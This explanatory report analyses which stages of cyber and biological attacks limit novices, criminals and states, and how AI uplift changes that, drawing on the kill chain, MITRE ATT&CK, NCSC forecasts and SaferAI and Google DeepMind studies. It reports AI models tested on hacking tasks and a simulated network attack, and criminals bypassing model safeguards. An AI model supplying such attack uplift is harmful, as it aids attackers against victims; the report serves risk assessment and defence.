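# Which stage of an attack limits attackers of different skill, and where AI removes the limit

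## Attack stages and attacker tiers

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems to spy, steal, extort or disrupt. A biological attack is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin. In both, the attacker has to choose a target, prepare a means of attack, deliver it to the target and make it work there. These steps, in order, are called the attack chain. An attacker who cannot manage one of them fails, however good they are at the others.

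The stage at which an attack fails, if it does, tends to differ between a beginner with a downloaded program, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service. AI models can write software, look for flaws in it and answer technical questions in biology, so they may help an attacker get past a stage that used to be too hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Deciding at which stages such safeguards belong requires a list of stages and a way of classifying attackers, and security researchers have produced more than one of each.

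### The kill chain

The best-known list of stages comes from Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it describes how forces find and strike a target, and drew up a version for computer intrusions. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches possible targets and picks one.
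2. Weaponisation: the attacker joins malicious software to an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and packs the two into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, because of a software flaw or because a user fell for a trick.
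5. Installation: the attacker leaves a backdoor, so that access lasts.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now work inside the network by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for, typically stealing data.

An intruder has to get through all seven stages, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the common view at the time.

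That holds for a single attempt, but a campaign is harder to stop. In the paper's example, an attacker tries three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the attacker returns with the same exploit, new packaging and a new delivery route, and gets past the defences that worked in December, but a later defence stops the attack. By June the defenders have every stage covered from weaponisation to command and control. Blocking a stage therefore stops one attempt, and how much that matters depends on whether the attacker can find a way round the block next time. A well-funded espionage group usually can, but a beginner who was following instructions may have nothing else to try.

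### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attack scenarios, including a typical ransomware case. In this scenario, a criminal group gets into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The group copies the company's files before encrypting them so that it can also threaten to publish them, a tactic called double extortion.

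The group first looks for companies that run the vulnerable application (reconnaissance). It then writes, buys or rents an exploit and the encrypting software (weaponisation). Delivery and exploitation happen almost simultaneously because the group attacks the application directly over the internet, so no employee has to open anything. Next, the group installs a backdoor (installation) and sets up a link to its own server (command and control). All the harm to the company comes in the seventh stage, when the group moves from the first machine to the important ones, copies the files, encrypts them and sends its demand.

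So the kill chain gives the least detail about the stage where a ransomware group does much of its work. That is because Hutchins and colleagues were writing about espionage and wanted defenders to catch intruders before the break-in. The model puts moving through a network, stealing data and encrypting it under a single heading, so we can't use it to tell which of these steps criminals get stuck on.

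### The MITRE catalogue

In 2013, staff at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, set out to catalogue what intruders do once they are inside a Windows network (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given moment, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The catalogue later grew to cover preparation and other kinds of system, and by 2025 it had 14 tactics.

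Two of the 14 tactics come before the break-in: reconnaissance, and resource development, which is assembling what the operation needs. Initial access is getting into the network, and execution is running malicious code there. Four more tactics secure the attacker's position. Persistence is keeping the foothold, privilege escalation is gaining higher permissions, defence evasion is avoiding detection, and credential access is obtaining account names and passwords. Discovery is learning how the network is laid out, and lateral movement is getting from the first compromised machine to others. Collection is gathering the data the attacker wants, command and control is communicating with the compromised machines, and exfiltration is taking the data out. Impact is manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data, including the encryption in a ransomware attack.

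MITRE's ATT&CK framework now has 15 tactics. *Updates* (2026) reports that MITRE split defence evasion into stealth and defence impairment in April 2026. MITRE describes stealth as hiding one's actions behind normal-looking behaviour, and defence impairment as breaking the security tools themselves. Studies from before the split, including the one by Murray and colleagues, use the earlier 14 tactics.

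MITRE lists the tactics from left to right, but an attack need not follow that order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the catalogue with the kill chain because an intruder's goals change during an operation and some tactics may never come up. The same tactic can also recur. In the ransomware case, the group may look around, steal a password and move to another machine, then repeat these steps, stealing better passwords, until it reaches the machines it wants. A criminal who starts with a bought login needs no exploit to get in.

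The loose order of tactics makes it hard to calculate an attack's chance of success. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability of success per tactic, covering every time the attacker uses it, and assume that the attack works only if every included tactic does. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. A method that has worked once for lateral movement will probably work again, so the second move is easier than the first, and an attacker who maps only half a network may still find what they need.

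### Classing the attackers

Three tiers of attacker are enough for most purposes: novices, mid-tier criminals and state actors. The published scales divide attackers differently, and much of the evidence uses their terms.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts attackers into three groups to estimate how much AI would help each one. The top group is highly capable states, which have strong skills in both AI and cyber operations and ample resources. The middle group includes other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime, which have the skills but some limits on resources. The bottom group is less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), who have novice skills and little money.

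In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a finer scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies can protect their models from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions. The five levels correspond roughly to the British groups and the three tiers as follows.

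| Level | Resources behind one operation | Nearest NCSC group | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Bottom | Novice |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own infrastructure | Between bottom and middle | Mid-tier criminal, lower end |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Middle | Mid-tier criminal |
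| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Middle or top | State actor |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | Top | State actor |

The steps between levels are uneven. From OC2 to OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold and the attacker changes from one person to a team, so "mid-tier criminal" can mean anything from a competent individual to a syndicate. RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum and names actors only as examples.

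The British grouping puts organised crime beside capable states because of their skill. This may be reasonable for a defender, since the two can look much alike from inside a network, but it is less helpful for working out what limits each of them. A state agency can draw on legal cover and intercepted communications and can spend a year on one important target, while a criminal group has to make its money back. A finding about the middle group that mixes the two may describe neither very well.

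RAND's scale raises a different difficulty because it rates operations, while the three tiers rate people. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks at thousands of addresses is running an OC1 operation. A capable group's low-priority work counts as OC2, and its serious efforts may count as OC3. To apply the scale to people, Murray and colleagues define an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. This works as long as readers remember that most of such an actor's operations may be much cruder.

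OC3 also contains insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, alongside crime syndicates. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment. But a syndicate has expertise and must find a way in, while an employee starts with access and may not know how to hack. Findings about OC3 therefore apply to mid-tier criminals only after one excludes the insiders.

The levels describe what an operation is comparable to, so if a lone beginner with an AI model could match ten professionals, the operation would rate as OC3 even though the person was still a beginner. To show what AI changes, an attacker's tier has to be based on what they could do without it.

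The higher tiers are also less well understood. RAND found that experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 operations can do than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. MITRE's catalogue draws mainly on public reporting, so it also underrepresents these attacks.

### The biological counterpart

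A biological attack also divides into broad stages: intent and planning, acquisition, production, preparation for use, and release. After planning the attack, a group has to obtain the organism or toxin, make enough of it, and make it usable before releasing it.

The resemblance to the kill chain is limited. An intruder whose exploit fails can often try another target the same afternoon, but acquisition, production and preparation are physical work with dangerous material, where a failure can delay an attacker by months. These stages also draw on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and watching and that is hard to pass on in writing.

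The tiers also need adjusting for biology, because a terrorist organisation's placement at RAND's OC3 would reflect its hacking ability, not its laboratory skill. In biology, a novice is someone without laboratory training, and a state programme has institutes and permanent staff. Between these two, the nearest equivalent to a cybercrime syndicate is a well-funded group with a few trained members.

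### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker could do by other available means, such as search engines, textbooks, hired help and the criminal market. A model that writes ransomware gives little uplift to somebody who can already rent better ransomware. Not all studies use the same baseline. Murray and colleagues compare against a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to help.

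Their model also makes it possible to separate the forms that uplift takes. Expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is a product of four numbers:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. It doubles if AI brings in another 100 groups just like them, or if it lets the original groups work twice as fast. Before AI, something stopped the new groups from attacking, possibly a single stage, and a safeguard at that stage might keep them out. The original groups could already complete every stage, and AI has only saved them labour.

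Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Capability uplift means that better skills let more people launch sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift means that attacks grow in scale and speed. Murray and colleagues group extra attackers and extra attempts together as "volume uplift", which is useful for adding up harm but less useful for deciding how to respond to it.

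The third form is harder targets. The number of groups and attempts may stay the same while the victims become larger, richer or better defended. To look for this, Murray and colleagues paired some of their scenarios, with the same type of criminal group attacking a small company and then a large one, and the same type of state group attacking a small infrastructure facility and then a large one. They also count "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success per attempt. This often underlies the other forms, since making a stage easier can allow people who used to fail at it to succeed, and people who already succeeded to attack harder targets.

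Whether AI's help shows up in the data as more attempts or as a higher success rate depends partly on which stage it makes easier. Murray and colleagues treat reconnaissance and resource development as certain to succeed in some scenarios, because an attacker who fails at either never launches the attack. Those failures are counted instead as fewer attempts per year. Help with these early stages would raise the number of attacks but could leave the success rate unchanged, so a study that measured only the success rate would miss it.

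## What it means for a stage to limit an attacker

The limiting stage, or bottleneck, is the stage that would most increase an attacker's success if it were no longer an obstacle. Researchers also use "bottleneck" more loosely to mean the stage where an attacker is most likely to fail, the stage that takes the most time and money, or the stage that an attacker has to carry out personally because nobody sells it. These meanings can refer to different stages of the same attack, so two studies may name different bottlenecks without disagreeing about the facts. Some limits on attackers are not stages, such as having no wish to attack or being afraid of prison.

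### The stage most likely to fail

If an attack works only when every stage works, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Each chance assumes that the attacker has already got through the stages before it. For an attack with three stages:

chance of success = chance of entry × chance of moving inside, once in × chance of achieving the objective, once there

Murray and colleagues build their risk models on this rule, and so do Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposes common limits on dangerous AI capabilities.

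Doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the attack's overall chance of success. A weak stage matters more only because it has more room to improve. Perfecting a stage that works half the time doubles the overall chance, while perfecting one that works 5% of the time multiplies it by twenty. In general, raising a stage's chance from p to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1/p, so the limiting stage is the one with the lowest p.

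The table applies the rule to three attackers, using invented figures. The last column adds an AI that has a 0.6 chance of completing the movement stage, no matter who runs it.

| Attacker | Entry | Movement inside | Final objective | Overall | Overall with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mid-tier criminal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| State actor | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.342 | 0.342 |

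The AI makes the novice twelve times as likely to succeed and the mid-tier criminal 1.2 times as likely. The state actor gains nothing, because its own staff already succeed at movement nine times in ten and it has no reason to use the AI. A single figure for how much the AI helps attackers would hide these differences.

The AI also changes which stage limits each attacker. Before the AI, the novice's worst stage by far was movement. With it, the novice succeeds at movement 60% of the time, the final objective 50%, and entry only 40%, so entry is now the limiting stage. Making movement perfect would now multiply the novice's overall success by only 1.7, compared with 2.5 for entry. The mid-tier criminal was originally limited equally by movement and the final objective, both at 50%, but with the AI only the final objective is the limit. A finding about which stage stops novices can therefore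 go out of date as soon as a model gets good at that stage.

Help at one stage also adds more successful attacks when the other stages are easy. Suppose a second tool raises the novice's chance of entry from 0.4 to 0.8. This doubles overall success, from 0.01 to 0.02 without the movement AI and from 0.12 to 0.24 with it, so the tool adds twelve times as many successful attacks when the novice also has the movement AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation in ordinary jobs, contains a similar result, in which the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also take over the neighbouring steps. A test of one skill in isolation may therefore show little practical benefit until the model can do the rest.

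The number of stages matters as well as their difficulty. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological release as a series of steps. It assumes that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, and that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. In this model, the culprit is most likely to be a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls.

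An invented example shows why. A weak actor has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step, a powerful actor has a 0.9 chance, and there are a thousand weak actors for every powerful one. With five steps, a powerful actor is about 59,000 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, so powerful actors cause nearly all the releases. With two steps, a powerful actor is only 81 times as likely to succeed, so weak actors cause about twelve times as many releases as powerful ones. An AI that takes over whole steps could therefore change who the typical attacker is, even if it doesn't help with the remaining steps. Sandberg and Nelson found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly determines how far an actor gets, which fits the 1/p rule.

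### The stage that costs most

An attacker who could get through every stage may still run out of time or money. If a stage takes a share s of the time or money needed for an attack and then no longer needs any, the attacker can carry out 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks with the same resources. The number of attacks doubles if the stage took half of what each attack needed, but rises by only 11% if it took a tenth.

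Rodriguez and colleagues define a "bottleneck" as any stage that accounts for at least 10% of an attack's total cost. An attack can have several bottlenecks under this definition, and removing one may change fairly little.

The stage that takes the most time can differ from the stage with the lowest chance of success. Suppose that every stage in the three-attacker example takes ten days of work, and that an attacker who fails at a stage gives up. Without AI, the novice always spends ten days on entry, reaches the movement stage in 40% of attempts, and reaches the final stage in 2%. An average attempt therefore takes 10 + 4 + 0.2 = 14.2 days, and entry accounts for 70% of that time. Measured by time spent, entry is the novice's bottleneck, but movement is much harder. Movement stops 95% of the attempts that reach it, compared with 60% for entry.

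An AI that removed all the labour from movement without making it more reliable would let the novice launch about 1.4 times as many attacks, while one that made movement certain to succeed would multiply the novice's chance of success per attempt by twenty.

In the same example, each stage takes both attackers the same number of days, but a stage's share of the total time for one tier still does not apply to another. The state actor usually gets through the early stages and spends time on the later ones too, so its average attempt takes about 28 days, and entry accounts for only 36% of them.

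Attackers also face different prices for the same stage. If an expert spends 50 days of a 100-day attack writing the software, free software would double the number of attacks the expert could launch. For a criminal who rents equivalent software for the price of two days' work, an attack takes the equivalent of 52 days' work, so free software would allow only 4% more attacks. A novice who can neither write nor rent the software has no meaningful cost share for that stage, because more days would not get the job done. The cost rule doesn't apply to the novice until AI makes the stage possible.

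Rodriguez and colleagues collected cost estimates for a median-skilled security expert at Google working without AI, so the estimates are a better guide to what slows down a competent professional than to what stops a beginner.

### The stage that nobody sells

Attackers can buy their way past some stages. Criminals sell stolen logins and rent out ransomware, and one of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled begins with an attacker buying credentials. For a buyer, such a stage requires money instead of skill, so the cost rule applies to it rather than the product rule.

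In the example, entry was the novice's limiting stage with the movement AI, at 0.4. If the novice can buy a login that works 80% of the time, overall success rises to 0.24, the same as for the mid-tier criminal with the same AI. So although entry is the novice's weakest stage, it limits them only while they can't afford such a login.

A ranking of stages by difficulty can therefore mislead if it doesn't show which stages attackers can buy their way through. AI matters more at stages where nothing is for sale, because it can help people who had no way to get past them before.

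Attackers in different tiers also differ in what they can or will buy. A buyer needs money, has to find a seller, and has to trust that the seller is neither a fraud nor a police officer. A novice may fail on all three, and an intelligence agency might refuse to buy because the seller could expose the operation. Hiring a specialist for a biological attack would be riskier still, because the specialist would have to learn something about the plan and agree to take part.

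### Limits other than skill

Many people could carry out some kind of attack but never try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) treats willingness to attack separately from ability. It models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, with separate estimates of who could make a virus, who would be stopped by the authorities or otherwise fail to carry out the plan, and who would try at all. It makes these estimates separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else.

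Righetti assumes that in a given year about 0.3 in a million people with biology doctorates would try to make a virus, and about 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates. In the main AI scenario, a future model teaches laboratory skills and helps plan the operation. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rises less than the number of capable people, largely because most of the newly capable come from groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try.

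These figures are one researcher's judgements about events with almost no track record, and the 90% range for the second is 0.15% to nearly 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave broadly similar medians, with the same wide uncertainty. The model is more useful for showing how the parts fit together than for its numbers.

Motive and ability are also linked. In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the proportion of science and engineering graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. People may well be more willing to attempt something that looks feasible. If so, a model that removes a technical barrier also weakens the limit set by lack of motive.

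Fear of arrest limits how often criminals attack, as well as whether they start. Murray and colleagues used language models to stand in for cybersecurity experts in most of their scenarios. In explaining their estimates, these simulated experts cited the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure as reasons why AI might not greatly increase the number of attacks per criminal. This is weak evidence, since it comes from models imitating experts, but the reasoning is plausible, because a gang that can already attack more companies than it dares to has little use for an AI that makes attacks faster.

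Coordination can limit attackers even when they have every skill they need. The leaders of an operation that needs a hundred people have to recruit them, divide the work and keep all of them quiet. AI could ease this limit by doing some people's jobs, so that fewer people have to know about the plan. A test of technical skill would not measure this change.

### How far the product rule holds

The product rule is exact if each chance is the chance that a particular attacker passes that stage after passing the earlier ones. Researchers often have to estimate the chances separately, from different attackers, and then multiply them. The result can be badly wrong because an attacker who is good at one stage tends to be good at the next.

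If half the attackers in a population have a 0.9 chance of passing each of three stages and the other half have a 0.1 chance, the average chance at every stage is 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of 0.125, but the true rate is 0.365, nearly three times as high. Half of the attempts would fail at the first stage, but only 18% of the remaining attempts would fail at the second and 11% at the third. The first stage would look like the bottleneck because it filters out most of the unskilled attackers, even though all three stages are equally hard for any given attacker. Separating attackers by tier reduces this error, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neither varies the stage chances by tier nor allows for correlation between stages.

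Anterola and colleagues also found a large gap between two estimates of the chance of completing a whole attack. Multiplying the figures for each stage, adapted from the small-company ransomware case of Murray and colleagues, gave 0.084. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts, or 0.60. Anterola and colleagues leave this sevenfold difference as an open question. Correlation between stages need not explain much of it. The simulation had a fixed way in, and treating entry as certain would raise the product to 0.14. The rest could also arise because one figure describes a criminal attack on a business and the other describes an AI model in a test network.

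Modelling the dependence between stages properly takes many numbers. The US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism this way in 2006, and a committee of the American National Academies reviewed the assessment in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The assessment had 17 stages, and the probabilities at most of them depended on what had happened earlier. A single stage could require as many as 72,576 probabilities. Experts had to estimate these for a kind of attack that has rarely happened.

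Success at one stage can also depend on how well the attacker carried out an earlier one. Murray and colleagues treat each stage as a pass or a fail, but point out that good reconnaissance produces more convincing phishing emails, and that a clumsy entry can leave traces that make a later stage harder. An AI that improved only reconnaissance might therefore raise the measured success rate at entry.

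Attackers can also try again. If each attempt at a stage has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The novice with a 0.4 chance of entry has a 92% chance of getting into at least one of five companies. If attempts take little effort and the attacker doesn't care which company is the victim, the final objective, at 0.5, replaces entry as the limit. A state that wants one particular ministry's files cannot switch to another victim. Repetition also helps little if each attempt fails for the same reason, for instance because every target has fixed the flaw that the exploit relies on.

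Attackers can also get around an obstacle by using another technique. Suppose an attacker has a 0.4 chance of getting in by phishing and a 0.3 chance through a software flaw. If the two chances are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance of entry is 0.58. Blocking phishing entirely cuts it to 0.3, about half, because the attacker can still use the flaw.

How far success falls also depends on how attackers choose their method. The Homeland Security assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. If attackers pick phishing or the software flaw at random, half keep trying phishing after it stops working, and average success falls from 0.35 to 0.15. Attackers who choose deliberately would start with phishing and switch to the flaw, so their success would fall only from 0.4 to 0.3. A model with random choices can therefore make a safeguard look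 far more effective than it would be against attackers who notice it.

Finally, the product rule treats each completed stage as permanent, but defenders can undo an attacker's progress. If they notice an intruder moving between machines, they can close the original way in and reset the stolen passwords, forcing the attacker to start again. An intruder who needs ten moves, each with a 5% risk of detection, has only a 60% chance of finishing them unnoticed, even if every move works technically. In some scenarios, Murray and colleagues leave evasion out as a separate stage or treat it as certain to succeed, because the chances at other stages already include it. This avoids counting evasion twice, but makes it harder to see when detection is what limits the attacker.

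Detection could reverse the benefit of AI for some attackers. Suppose the movement AI in the three-attacker example alerts defenders, which lowers the chance of achieving the final objective from 0.5 to 0.3 for anyone who uses it. The novice's overall chance of success is then 0.072, still seven times what it was without AI. The mid-tier criminal's chance falls from 0.20 to 0.144, so this attacker would do better to move through the network by hand.

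## Expert estimates of cost and AI help at each stage

Figures for each stage of an attack have to come from expert estimates, because attackers don't publish their budgets or failures and victims often keep quiet. Google DeepMind asked what each stage costs, and Britain's NCSC forecast how much AI would help at each one. A group led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, estimated the chance of success with and without AI.

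### What thirteen major attacks would cost to repeat

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their survey in March 2025. They chose thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, great economic damage or state-level espionage. The list includes the Stuxnet sabotage program, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and data breaches at Target, Equifax and Marriott.

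Ten of Google's offensive-security experts each reviewed two of the cases. For every stage of the kill chain, they read a detailed description of what the attackers had done, then estimated how many working days and how much money a median-skilled security expert at Google would need to repeat it without AI. Seven cases had two reviewers, who read each other's reasoning and could change their figures. The other six had one reviewer and anonymous comments from a second expert. The researchers priced labour at $500,000 a year, calculated each stage's share of the total cost, and called any stage with a share of at least 10% a bottleneck.

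The last column below applies the cost rule from the previous section. It gives the factor by which the number of attacks could grow, with the same total resources, if the stage no longer required any.

| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost | Attacks if the stage were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | × 1.56 |
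| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | × 1.24 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | × 1.21 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | × 1.11 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | × 1.09 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | × 1.07 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | × 1.03 |

The paper is unclear about whether these averages cover all thirteen cases or only those in which the stage was a bottleneck. They almost certainly cover all thirteen, because they add up to about 100% and four of them are below 10%, which would be impossible if the averages excluded cases below 10%.

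If an AI did all the weaponisation, using none of the expert's resources, this expert could carry out about 1.56 times as many attacks. If it also did the reconnaissance, the figure would be about 2.2, because the two stages together take 55% of the resources on average. The shares varied considerably between cases. Weaponisation took less than a tenth of the resources in four of the thirteen cases, and in the big data breaches the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages.

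The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 distorts the averages for actions on objectives, the final stage. The intruders got into many organisations at once through a tampered software update, so most of the work presumably came afterwards. Without SolarWinds, this stage's average share of the cost falls from 17.60% to 11.00%, and its average cost from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all thirteen cases, this stage made up about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds, or more than $6 million.

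The main objection to the survey is that it gives the cost of each stage for only one skill level. The cost of weaponisation would be quite different for a criminal who rents software or a beginner who can't write it. The experts also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need, but the published averages don't give separate figures for such an attacker, and nobody estimated the costs for a novice.

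The cases are some of the most damaging attacks on record, and several needed software written for a single purpose, so weaponisation probably takes a larger share here than in an ordinary ransomware attack. The experts also knew the attackers' successful plan, so their estimates may leave out much of what real attackers spend on approaches that fail.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on skills related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including one of the twelve hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of operational security tasks (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% of malware development tasks, 11% of information-gathering tasks and 6% of tasks that involved exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale. These scores are now out of date,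 but the cost estimates are less dated because they describe work done without AI.

### The British forecasts

In January 2024 the NCSC used classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources to forecast how much AI would help attackers over the following two years. It rated this help in a grid of five activities and three groups of attackers. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "no uplift", minimal, moderate, "uplift" with no qualifier (marked "plain") and significant.

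| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Plain |
| Phishing, password theft and other social engineering | Plain | Plain | Significant, but starting low |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, but starting low |
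| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Plain | Plain | Plain |

The NCSC gave its highest rating to social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) by the least skilled attackers. AI could already write convincing messages without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. The NCSC also expected AI to help all three groups with exfiltration, because a model that summarises documents quickly can pick out the ones worth stealing.

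The only "no uplift" rating in the grid is for lateral movement by the least skilled attackers. The NCSC thought that moving through a network, like finding flaws and writing malware, would still depend on human expertise in the near term. AI would make existing methods more efficient, which helps only people who already know them. The agency therefore expected novices to break into more devices and accounts without getting better at moving through the network afterwards. These break-ins could still do a lot of damage, since criminals can use or sell the access, and the agency thought easier access would likely add to the ransomware threat.

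The row for tools is harder to interpret. The NCSC wrote that any limited help with malware would very probably go to attackers who were already capable, yet its grid gives novices a higher rating than organised crime. This is probably because the NCSC expected capable groups to build and sell AI-enabled tools, so a novice who started with almost nothing could gain more than a gang that already had good software.

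In its forecast, the NCSC assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the two years, and warned that a breakthrough could change its view of malware and of exploits for unknown flaws. The grid also rates how much AI was expected to help with each activity, but not how hard the activity was without AI. A rating of significant uplift in phishing could mean that novices had been failing at it, or only that they could now send many more messages.

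The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), dropped the grid and shifted its focus from phishing to software flaws. The agency judged that the most significant development would very probably be AI help with finding flaws and writing exploits. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. It also expected the most skilled attackers to use AI to find unknown flaws, if they could adapt models or build their own.

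The NCSC still thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. It expected novices to gain from a low base, mainly because skilled criminals would bypass the safeguards on AI models and sell the results as a service. It expected this gain only in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The assessment doesn't mention lateral movement, so it is unclear whether the NCSC still holds its 2024 judgement of "no uplift" there.

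The NCSC has published newer forecasts. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* gives projections to 2028, and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient while leaving their goals much the same. At the start of November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

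### How SaferAI built its models

Murray and colleagues, the group led by SaferAI, published their nine risk models in December 2025. Each model starts with a baseline, the yearly harm from one kind of attack without useful AI. The paper sets out one model in full, for ransomware attacks on small companies, and that model gives a good idea of how much guesswork the others contain.

The researchers began with about 700 "affiliates", the individuals and groups who carry out attacks using ransomware rented from a supplier. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups at OC3, and that 80 of those groups targeted companies of the right size. Of these 80, they estimated that 32 both stole and encrypted files, and that about ten got in through a software flaw. They estimated that each group makes about 200 attempts a year, a compromise between 150 (based on staff time), 350 (based on past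 successes) and 400 (which they thought a group might need to stay paid and motivated).

They then estimated the chance of success for each MITRE tactic at which the attack could fail. The table gives the most likely values for the baseline and for two levels of AI.

| Tactic | Without AI | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
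| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery | 85% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection | 90% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Command and control | 90% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Exfiltration | 85% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 82% | 84% |

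Without AI, the nine chances multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed 128 times, costing victims roughly $800,000 each time, or about $102 million in total. Most of this is the cost of recovery, at $650,000 per successful attack. The ransom averages $165,000 because the researchers assumed that only 30% of victims pay.

By the product rule, execution is the limiting stage for this gang, at 50%, because antivirus or monitoring software may stop the attackers' programs from running. This ranking is uncertain because the researchers' ranges overlap widely, from 20% to 90% for execution and from 25% to 90% for initial access. The victim's decision whether to pay limits the gang's income more than any technical stage does.

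### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues estimated what AI changes using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons together, and then estimate alone again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

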